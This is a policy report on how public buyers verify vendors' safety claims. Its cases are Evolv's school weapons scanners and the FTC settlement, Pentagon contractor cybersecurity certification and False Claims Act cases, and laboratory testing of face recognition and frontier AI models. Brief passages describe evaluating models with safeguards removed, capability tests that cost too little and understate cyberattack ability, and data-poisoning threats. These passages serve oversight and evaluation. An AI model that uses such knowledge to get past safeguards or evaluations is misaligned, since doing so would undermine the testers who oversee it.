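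Utica discovered the problem when a student was injured, and it then bought different equipment. The student sued Evolv, claiming that it had misrepresented its technology (Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023)). He also sued the city and the school district, so the buyer became a defendant over product failures it had little chance of finding in advance.

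### What the districts' contracts gave them

Evolv's school customers had signed multi-year subscriptions with no right to cancel. If a district left early, Evolv could recover all unpaid fees for the full term (Holyoak, 2024, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). The districts that later cancelled were paying about $18,500 per scanner per year. At that price, a district that left with ten scanners and two years remaining would have owed about $370,000.

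Ferguson explains that a party deceived into signing a contract may rescind it, even if the contract never mentions rescission. This ends future payments and entitles the party to its money back as far as possible. But a district would first have to prove a material misrepresentation. Utica's evidence would have included an injured student and a longer test report that had only just leaked. Most districts had neither a serious incident nor a test of their own, and a district that stopped paying and then lost in court would have owed payment for the full term.

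A sales claim is also a poor substitute for a performance commitment. If a contract had required the scanner to detect 95% of kitchen knives with blades over six inches and to set off alarms for no more than 20% of unarmed students, a district could have based a dispute on measurements rather than advertising. Both requirements must apply at the same setting, or the vendor could meet each one at a different setting.

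### The FTC's complaint and settlement

Evolv disclosed in October 2023 that the FTC was asking about its marketing. On 26 November 2024 the commissioners voted 5–0 to file a complaint and a settlement. The complaint alleged that Evolv's advertising claims were false or unsupported and that the company had misled customers about how independent the stadium test was. It also described a more sensitive setting that Evolv introduced in 2023 to catch more knives. Evolv said this setting would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and perhaps require extra staff.

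A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them.

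This rule helps buyers who cannot test because it makes the vendor responsible for having the evidence. A district suing for breach has to show that the scanner misses too many weapons, whereas the order requires Evolv to have evidence before it advertises a detection rate. The order also gives the FTC, but not the districts, the power to check by demanding documents, interviewing staff or posing as a customer.

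The order also let some schools cancel. It covered schools and districts that had contracted for Express between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, but excluded any that had

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying,
- bought 15 or more scanners, or
- added and deployed more scanners over 45 days after first using them.

The exclusions make some sense if the aim was to help customers who had relied on advertising instead of their own experience. But an ordinary pilot mostly measures false alarms. After running scanners for 30 days, a school could be equally satisfied whether no student had brought in a knife or several knives had passed unnoticed.

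The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could let customers cancel their contracts. The agency had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, but the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that this section does not let it recover customers' money. Holyoak argued that a new right to cancel rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund of future payments. Ferguson replied that the order only stopped Evolv from continuing to enforce contracts it had won by deception, though he thought it was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. Evolv agreed to the term, but another vendor could refuse it and make the FTC defend it in court, so other public buyers cannot count on the same help.

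### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Sixty-five customers with 237 scanners were eligible to cancel. Evolv (2025) reports that five of them, with 24 scanners, had cancelled by the time the window closed in March 2025. Those five kept using their scanners until the end of the school year. Another four had bought more. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* shows that Evolv had to refund any money paid in advance for the cancelled periods. Customers who cancelled did not get back what they had paid for earlier years.

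Evolv presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of satisfaction, and many probably were satisfied. But customers learned from the notice that they could keep their contracts by doing nothing. A district that left would have had to find and pay for a replacement, and the notice contained no new information about how many weapons its scanners missed. The decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanners detect weapons.

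The cancellations cost Evolv about $445,000 a year, or roughly a third of 1% of its revenue at the time. Revenue then grew from $64.6 million in the first half of 2025 to $90.1 million in the first half of 2026. By Evolv's count, more than 1,300 school buildings were using its products by February 2026.

Shareholders got more than the schools did. Evolv (2026) reports a $15 million settlement with investors who alleged that it had misled them about its products and accounts, with insurers paying all but about $700,000. A court gave preliminary approval in April 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was still investigating Evolv's marketing that August.

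The FTC's approach to AI has changed since the settlement. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company (Mintz, 2026). The review also covers Evolv's order, but the FTC would have to ask the court to modify it. Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in January 2025, had supported the Evolv order in full.

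### What alarm counts can establish

New York City tried Evolv's scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, 118 of the 130 alarms (91%) were false. StateScoop reported that the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". Evolv's chief executive had warned beforehand that subways were "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway, according to tnsafetycom's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*.

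School figures look worse by this measure. Dorchester County, Maryland, released seven months of records to Cera and Koppelman, who reported on them in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Baltimore school officials gave their own records to a city committee in January 2026, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*.

| | Scans | Alarms | Weapons found | False share of alarms |
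|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway pilot | 2,749 | 130 | 12 | 91% |
| Dorchester County, seven months | 145,460 | 33,515 | 123 | 99.6% |
| Baltimore, one school morning | 14,000 | About 4,200 | None in the previous school year | Nearly all |

A scanner can be useful even if a high share of its alarms are false. Very few students carry weapons, so even a good scanner will mostly stop unarmed students, and Dorchester may consider finding 123 weapons worth 33,000 bag checks. But its staff found a weapon about once in every 272 alarms, and it is hard to stay alert through so many false alarms. In Pittsburgh in November 2024, a scanner flagged a student's gun and the school still failed to confiscate it.

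Nobody knows how many weapons people carried past the scanners, so none of these figures gives a detection rate, which is the share of those weapons that the scanners caught. If one subway passenger in 10,000 carries a gun, there is a 76% chance that none of 2,749 passengers had one. In that case, a perfect scanner and one that could not detect guns would both find none. Baltimore's officials credit deterrence for their lack of finds, and they may be right, but missed weapons would also produce a low count.

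Districts can put an upper limit on the scanners' detection rate by recording every weapon that staff find inside the building. If Dorchester had found 20 more weapons on students who had passed through the scanners, the detection rate would have been at most 123 out of 143, or 86%. The true rate would probably have been lower, because some weapons are never found.

### The company's defence and the districts that stayed

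Evolv said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products, and that the company had consistently encouraged customers to test independently (SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*). The order leaves Evolv free to sell the same scanner, but the FTC also alleged in its complaint that the product itself, Express, did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

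Many districts defended the scanners. Columbus said they had reduced the number of guns in its high schools. Alexandria, Virginia, reported 71% fewer weapons-related incidents in its secondary schools during a pilot. In Prince William County, the number of weapons found, excluding firearms, fell by 72% in a year. These declines are some evidence of deterrence, since searching everyone should turn up more weapons if students keep bringing them. A comparison with similar schools that had no scanners would make the evidence stronger. Cera and Koppelman collected most of these accounts for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund held Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news about the company.

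Schools in Upper Darby, near Philadelphia, began using Evolv scanners two weeks after the FTC acted and found a knife and brass knuckles on the first day (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new weapons detection system at Upper Darby schools found brass knuckles* (2024)). Like the stadium test, these finds show that the scanner can catch knives, but they don't show how many it misses.

Lawrence Fernandez, who runs security for the Madera district in California, had better reason to be confident. He asked law enforcement officers to walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable", and he says the scanners worked, although some small knives could get through on lighter settings. Rio Rancho in New Mexico says its security staff routinely test its scanners' accuracy. Neither district gave figures, but both had found a way to check the product without knowledge of machine learning.

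A district would learn more from such a test by running it at the setting it uses every morning and counting false alarms at that setting. If the scanner detected the same type of kitchen knife in all thirty walk-throughs, that would suggest it misses that type at most about 10% of the time. The officers should vary where they carry the knife, including in a backpack full of books and next to a laptop, because a student hiding a knife will probably use places like these.

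## Cybersecurity promises by defence contractors

Cybersecurity provides the longest record of a technical safety term that the buyer seldom checked. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) estimates that about 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. Since 2017 the Pentagon has required those companies to meet 110 published security requirements, and for most of that time it took their word for it.

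### The clause and the contractors' own scores

The promise comes from clause 252.204-7012 in the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, a company under this clause must provide "adequate security", which generally means meeting 110 requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. After a cyber incident, the company must preserve images of the affected systems and give the Pentagon access to information and equipment. It must report the incident within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. It must also pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

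The requirements include staff training, two-factor login and risk monitoring. Many are easy to check individually. For example, an inspector can log in to an account and see whether the system requires a second proof of identity. The company can run the same check, so it has little excuse for a false answer, and self-attestation should be as reliable here as anywhere.

At first, defence contractors only had to attest that they were secure. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Pentagon tightened this requirement after a critical audit in 2019. The Pentagon began rating assessments as low, medium or high confidence. A company's own assessment was rated low. The rating was medium if officials reviewed the company's security plan and interviewed its staff, and high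 only if they inspected it on site.

Companies also post a score in a Pentagon database. Full compliance scores 110 points. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on its importance, so the lowest possible score is −203.

### What the checks found

Schoemaker and CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports four attempts to check whether contractors were keeping their cybersecurity promise.

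| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, 2019 | 9 contractors | Many controls unmet, including some of the most basic |
| Inspector general's review, 2022 | 10 research contractors | All 10 in violation |
| Pentagon report on its audits, 2022 | 117 suppliers | Hundreds of requirements unmet |
| Survey, 2022 | 300 suppliers | 70% claimed compliance, but 13% met the minimum |

Some of these results sound worse than they are. A company with a 99% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all 110 only about a third of the time, so even a careful contractor will often violate at least one. The "hundreds" of failures among 117 suppliers average roughly two to nine per supplier, if each audit covered the whole list. The 2019 finding is harder to excuse, because a company does not overlook the most basic controls by chance.

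The survey offers the most direct comparison between what contractors claimed and what they had done. At least 171 of the 300 companies (57%) claimed compliance they did not have. The figures rely on companies' own answers rather than inspections, and the companies that answered may not be typical. But companies have little reason to exaggerate their failings to a stranger, so the true gap is unlikely to be small.

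The Pentagon had also neglected its side of the arrangement. According to Schoemaker, the inspector general found in 2019 that officials had left security markings off documents and had not verified the security of contractors' networks. The Pentagon did not set training requirements for its staff until 2020, about three years after compliance became mandatory for contractors. In 2023 the inspector general found that staff were not consistently completing the training.

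### How the False Claims Act works

Since most officials were not checking, the main remedy has come from the False Claims Act, the federal fraud statute. In 2021 the Justice Department began an initiative to use it against contractors that break their cybersecurity promises.

To win, the government first has to show that the company made a false claim for payment, or a false statement in support of one. An invoice for parts can be false even if every part arrived, provided the company concealed that it had broken an important condition of the contract. The company must also have known that the claim or statement was false. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard count as knowledge, but an honest mistake does not.

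The falsehood must then be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government knows about a breach and still pays in full, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An official who learns that a contractor lacks two-factor login but keeps approving its invoices may therefore weaken a later fraud case.

A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The damages can be hard to establish. Suppose the Army pays $2 million for valves that work perfectly, from a company that kept the drawings on an insecure server. The company will argue that the Army lost nothing, and the Army will answer that it paid for secure handling and did not get it. If a court values the missing security at $200,000, the company owes $600,000 before penalties.

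Private citizens who know about a fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the case under seal so the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take it over. If it does, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If the whistleblower carries on alone and wins, the share is 25% to 30%. A 20% share of the $600,000 would be $120,000, which may not seem much to an engineer who expects to lose a career by reporting the fraud.

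The statute can help a buyer that has nobody to run a test, because people inside the company often already know what a test would show. But it depends on those people recognising that a statement is false and being willing to take the risk of reporting it.

### Two settlements

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* lists a $4.6 million settlement by MORSE Corp. According to the Justice Department's March 2025 account, the company posted a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the real score was −142, which implied unmet requirements worth 252 points rather than 6. The company did not correct the posted score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. Some of the failures dated from January 2018 and lasted about five years. A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000.

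The company held one of the early Maven contracts, and NGA chose it to run independent tests of the agency's AI models. The settlement shows that technical skill does not guarantee an accurate self-assessment, but it has no bearing on how well the company tests AI.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two affiliated companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls this the largest settlement of the cybersecurity initiative so far. Here too, a whistleblower filed the original suit. The companies worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, and the alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024.

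The government alleged that for much of that period the companies had no proper system security plans, the documents that describe a network and how it meets each requirement. It also alleged that they had failed to put required controls in place and, from February 2023, had stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the government's standards. The case settled before trial, so these remain allegations. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) points out that the government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach. The companies therefore paid only over the alleged false promise.

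Judging the quality of a security plan takes expertise, but an official with no technical training could have asked to see one and learned within a week if there was none. Some of the alleged breaches were this simple, and a phone call might have exposed them years before the lawsuit did.

Both settlements also show that this remedy is slow. A spy would have had years to take the drawings. The settlements also don't show how many companies are never caught. Schoemaker reports that the Pentagon's revised plans called for outside audits of about 78,000 companies' systems. Even if the share that overstated their compliance were only a tenth of what the 2022 survey implies, that would be about 4,500 companies, far more than the Justice Department has pursued. The penalties are large enough to worry a contractor's lawyers, but deterrence depends on the chance of detection, which is probably still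 low.

### The plan for outside certification

Congress ordered a framework for contractors' cybersecurity in its defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. The programme kept the 110 requirements and used third parties to verify that companies met them.

The first version of the Pentagon's cybersecurity rule would have sent outside assessors to more than 221,000 companies. Suppliers objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would be deciding who was qualified to bid for a contract, which is the government's job. After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of outside audits by 65%. The final rule, from October 2024, set three levels.

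| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Check under the 2024 rule | Check buyers may require since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Usually an accredited firm every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | Government assessors every three years | None at this level |

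At every level, companies must also affirm each year that they comply. This gives the government a new statement to rely on if it sues for fraud.

Under the plan, an assessor from an accredited firm would read a company's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test selected security measures. The company would choose and pay the firm, so the assessor would have the same reason to be lenient as any tester hired by a vendor. As partial protection, each assessment firm must first pass a government inspection of its own systems, and an accreditation body, The Cyber AB, enforces a code of conduct. However, in 2025 the DoD OIG recommended that The Cyber AB verify whether the certified assessors at firms it had already authorised worked there.

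### Cost, assessors and small firms

The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 would go to the assessment firm, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation and paperwork. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to about $594,000. According to CSIS, much of the difference is the cost of meeting the security requirements, which the Pentagon left out because companies with sensitive information should have been meeting them since 2017.

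A company that has already told the Pentagon it complies cannot easily use the larger figure, the cost of starting to comply, as an argument against certification. The objection is stronger for newcomers, which have to pay for new systems and an assessment before they can win their first contract, while established rivals spread those costs over existing work. It is also stronger for suppliers that handle no sensitive information, because some large contractors require them to meet Level 2 in case they receive some later.

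Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026 that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any repairs, or nearly $40,000 per employee. He did not ask for weaker requirements. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the witnesses mainly wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information properly. When it neglects to, companies can't tell which drawings need protection and end up protecting everything at their own expense.

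The supply of assessors was another worry. By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. If 78,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, each assessment firm would have to complete about 280 a year, more than one every working day, and each lead assessor would have to run about 90. GAO criticised the Pentagon for not documenting how it would deal with a shortage, and warned that issuing many waivers could undermine the programme.

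But the shortage may not have arrived yet. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) says many assessment firms had spare capacity for months because contractors were not ready for an inspection. Magna5 sells help with preparing for inspections, so it has an interest in saying this, but its account fits the audit results.

The Pentagon's staff were not ready either. By September 2025, 267 people had completed its introductory course on the programme, compared with the roughly 113,000 the programme's managers hoped for.

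### The programme in December 2026

The Pentagon began requiring certification through self-assessment on 10 November 2025. It planned a second phase a year later, which would have made outside assessments a widespread condition of new contracts, but suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*.

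National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that the suspension bars Pentagon buyers from demanding an outside or government certification, even for a contract where they think it necessary, and requires them to remove the demand from solicitations that contain it. The 110 requirements still apply. To enforce them, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and what the Department of War calls "select government-led assessments", so it has largely returned to the method that failed in the audits.

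Davies said that the Pentagon's request for advice from industry drew more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause, SC Media reported in September. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on reporting by Federal News Network, says respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, though some also named the assessors' fees. Cancelling the assessment does not remove the cost of the software licences unless the company then chooses to go without them.

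A task force has since suggested marking sensitive information more clearly, giving assessors more consistent guidance and possibly restarting the second phase with a narrower scope. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes these as short- and medium-term steps. They were still only options in late October, and outside certification remains suspended as of December 2026.

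Some private buyers may continue to require certification. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, 78% of contractors said they already had a Level 2 certificate or were working towards one, and only 23% of large contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin's customers probably care more about certification than most contractors do. Still, large contractors that are responsible for their suppliers' security have their own reasons to want proof of it.

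The Defense Department's pause in cyber certification may also increase contractors' legal risk from false statements. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, Ramish and Prince (2026) argue that contractors' own representations will face greater scrutiny now that no outside assessor checks them. An assessor might have caught an honest error before it led to a lawsuit. That risk protects the government only when a whistleblower comes forward.

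### How far the comparison with AI holds

Schoemaker wrote in May 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing to put AI risk management into federal contracts, and wanted the government to learn from this history. The CSET report recommends sorting AI systems by risk level and auditing vendors only where the risk justifies the cost. It also recommends training officials before the rules take effect and requiring vendors by contract to report incidents. Outside auditors would help, but the government would make the final decision.

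These are sensible recommendations for checking how a vendor works. An assessor could confirm that an AI company tests each version before release, keeps logs and has somebody responsible for incidents, but those checks would not establish whether the model gives good answers. Two inspectors will agree on whether a login page asks for a second proof of identity, whereas a chatbot may give different answers about the same benefit when claimants word their questions differently, and inspecting the vendor's paperwork would not reveal which answer is wrong. Cybersecurity has a milder form of this problem, since a company can meet all 110 requirements and still suffer a break-in.

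The comparison between CMMC and an AI certificate is weaker still because a CMMC certificate lasts three years, and a vendor that updates its model every month would release 36 versions in that time. Davies already thinks the programme depends too much on assessments at a single moment, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and company networks change far more slowly than language models. An AI certificate would have to cover one version for one use, or certify only that the vendor tests each new version properly.

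Schoemaker expects outside auditing to work better for AI than for contractors' networks, because the auditor would examine one product instead of a whole company. The precedent is FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which officials decide whether to approve a service after an outside auditor reports on it. But like GSA's shared tests on USAi, such an audit would miss errors that depend on an agency's own rules and records.

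The False Claims Act may carry over better than certification if buyers ask for statements more precise than "high accuracy". If a vendor certifies that it ran this version on 5,000 unseen cases and found 60 harmful errors, several of its engineers will know whether that is true. A buyer without testers could ask for such a statement with every new version. The vendor might still choose easy cases, but if it lied about the results, it would risk the same kind of False Claims Act case that MORSE faced.

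National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns contractors that they could face fraud claims for overstating a model's accuracy or falsely implying that they validated it under particular conditions. It says the Justice Department has already extended its cybersecurity initiative to false statements about AI, but names no case.

Policy since 2024 has followed the CSET report only in part. Schoemaker thought two categories of risky AI were too few, because they put an assembly-line sorting arm under the same rules as a missile seeker. The budget office's 2025 memorandum replaced both with a single high-impact category. Incident reporting has advanced further, since GSA clause 552.239-7001 now requires vendors that supply language models to civilian agencies to report incidents.

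In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and make contractors follow it. The framework must deal with threats such as unauthorised access and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. It is therefore more like the 110 requirements than a limit on harmful errors, and a vendor could satisfy it with a secure model that gives bad advice. Congress wants the framework to add to the CMMC programme, in which contractors mostly assess themselves for now.

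## Government laboratories and joint testing with AI companies

A government can employ testers in one laboratory rather than in every agency, check each product once and let every buyer read the result. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that wrote the 110 cybersecurity requirements, has tested face recognition this way for more than two decades. The United States and Britain now also have public institutes that test the most advanced AI models, but those institutes depend on the AI companies' cooperation.

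### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. A passport gate compares the traveller with one photo, while a police search compares a suspect with every photo in a database. In both cases somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system reports a match. As with a weapons scanner's sensitivity setting, there is a trade-off between misses and false positives, in which the system reports the wrong person. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false positives.

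A vendor that wants a NIST result submits its software, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendor has never seen. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST scientist Patrick Grother calls this the "gold standard" because it reduces the opportunities to cheat.

NIST lets a developer submit to its main tests only once every four months. NIST says the limit is partly meant to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data. A developer that could submit every night would learn a little about the hidden photos from each score. After a few hundred attempts, its software might work better on those photos than on the ones a police force uses.

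In December 2019 NIST released a report on demographic differences in face recognition algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. The trade publication ID Tech reports that it covered 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. Some of the algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. In database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to get a false match.

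A police force without engineers can use results like these to rule out a bad product. NIST runs every vendor's software on the same photographs, so a buyer can compare two products. The FactSheets that vendors send to American cities do not allow this comparison. The tests also give vendors a reason to improve. Brian Martin of IDEMIA, which sells face recognition, told Route Fifty that the tests were partly responsible for the technology's progress because they make everyone compete.

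### What Britain's laboratory found

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's work that their facial recognition algorithm performed well. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they still asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test it under operational conditions. They wanted results for three uses: cameras that scan a crowd, searches with a stored image, and photos an officer takes during an encounter.

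In its 2023 report, NPL found that the crowd-scanning system recognised 89% of the people it was looking for at a threshold of 0.6. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research centre, welcomed the test but pointed out that the differences by race, age and gender were statistically insignificant only at thresholds of 0.6 or above.

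Even there, a statistically insignificant difference does not prove equal treatment. Suppose 60,000 people walk past a camera and 6,000 of them belong to one minority. At one false alert per 6,000 people, the system should produce about ten false alerts, about one of them for a member of the minority. If the true rate for the minority were twice as high, the system would produce about two false alerts for that group, and a tester could not distinguish the increase from chance.

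NPL later tested a different system, which British police use to search more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. It found large differences at a lower threshold. The table gives the published false positive rates, the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the database.

| Person in the search image | False positive rate | False positives in 10,000 such searches |
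|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black man | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 990 |

An officer should compare the faces before acting on a match, so a false match does not automatically lead to an arrest. But the officer sees a candidate the computer has already picked out, and the system would send officers false matches for Black women far more often than for white people.

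### What the police did with the result

Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

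For every 1,000 searches, the number returning a potential match fell from 560 to 140. The police had reason to worry, since some of the 420 searches that no longer returned a match might have led to the right person, but the drop alone doesn't show how many. If 20 of them would have identified the offender, the other 400 would have given officers only innocent people to look into. The forces needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches before deciding. NPL could measure the errors at each setting, but the police had to decide how many false matches to accept for each real lead, and they did so without telling the public.

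The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that the ICO had not been told, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A good laboratory had done the test, but for more than a year the result went only to people who had a reason to keep using the system.

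The Home Office then said it had bought a new algorithm, which an independent test had found to have no statistically significant bias. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the department planned further tests in early 2026. The department also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use face recognition. A better algorithm, like a better weapons scanner, can reduce both false positives and false negatives, while moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

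### Why a laboratory result may not carry over

The size of the database can change the result dramatically. One false alert per 60,000 passers-by with 1,000 faces on the watchlist works out at one per 60 million comparisons. If comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search of N photos is

1 − (1 − 1/60,000,000)ᴺ

The chance of a false match is about one in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 photos, as NPL found, and about 27% for 19 million photos. The second figure illustrates what could happen if a force relied on a good result from a small watchlist when searching the national database. It is not an estimate of that database's error rate, because the database uses different software and settings.

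The photographs also differ, since a passport photo is evenly lit and taken straight on, while a shop camera may catch a suspect from above in the rain. A system that confuses young women with one another will also make more mistakes when the database contains many of them. A laboratory can reproduce some of these conditions if somebody describes them, but its tests will miss changes nobody reports, such as a town moving its cameras or lowering the match threshold.

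These problems are more serious for language models. A face search has one right answer, which NIST can check because it knows who is in each photograph. A benefits chatbot has to apply local rules, and its vendor may update it every month. At that rate, a laboratory that tests three versions a year, the most NIST would accept from one face recognition developer, would leave nine of the twelve untested.

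### What the American and British institutes can test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models, the most capable AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

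These agreements let the government test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses every question about a dangerous pathogen, testers learn that its safeguards work on those questions, but not what it could tell someone who got past them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use questions they could not send to a commercial service.

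Britain's AI Security Institute also gets access to leading models before release. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million (about $88 million), before the new money |
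| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Access before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Direct regulatory power over companies | None | None |
| Public reports on models | Halted in June 2026 | Continuing |

Estimates of the gap between British and American funding differ because of the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of the two-year, $10 million loan and puts British funding at almost six times the American figure. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counts only the annual $10 million budget and puts it at about one-eighth of the British one.

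In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model completes a difficult cyberattack in 2% of its attempts. Testers who can afford only ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, so the model would usually look harmless to them. Testers who can afford 200 attempts have a 98% chance.

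The American centre also has trouble keeping leaders and hiring staff. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that qualified testers can easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

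The centre still has a good technical reputation. Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest in Washington, but notes that in documents published with their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. That may reflect the difference in staff and computing power more than skill, and may also reflect what each body lets the companies publish.

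### Who can withdraw, who can publish and who hears the results

Cooperation is voluntary in both countries, so a company that dislikes a result can refuse the next test. Companies have reasons to keep cooperating, because government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private laboratory may not, and a public quarrel with them would look bad. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money. But a company is most likely to withdraw when it expects a damaging result, which is when the public most needs the test.

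Government access to a model is more secure when a purchase contract provides for it. The GSA clause for language models gives the government the right to run automated assessments, so a vendor that blocks them breaches its contract. The centre could help agencies that have no testers use that right. It would still need the companies' goodwill for anything the clause doesn't cover, such as a model that no agency has bought or a version without safeguards.

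In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how well a model plans cyberattacks could help an attacker choose one. But by the summer purchasing officers had lost a source they could read in May.

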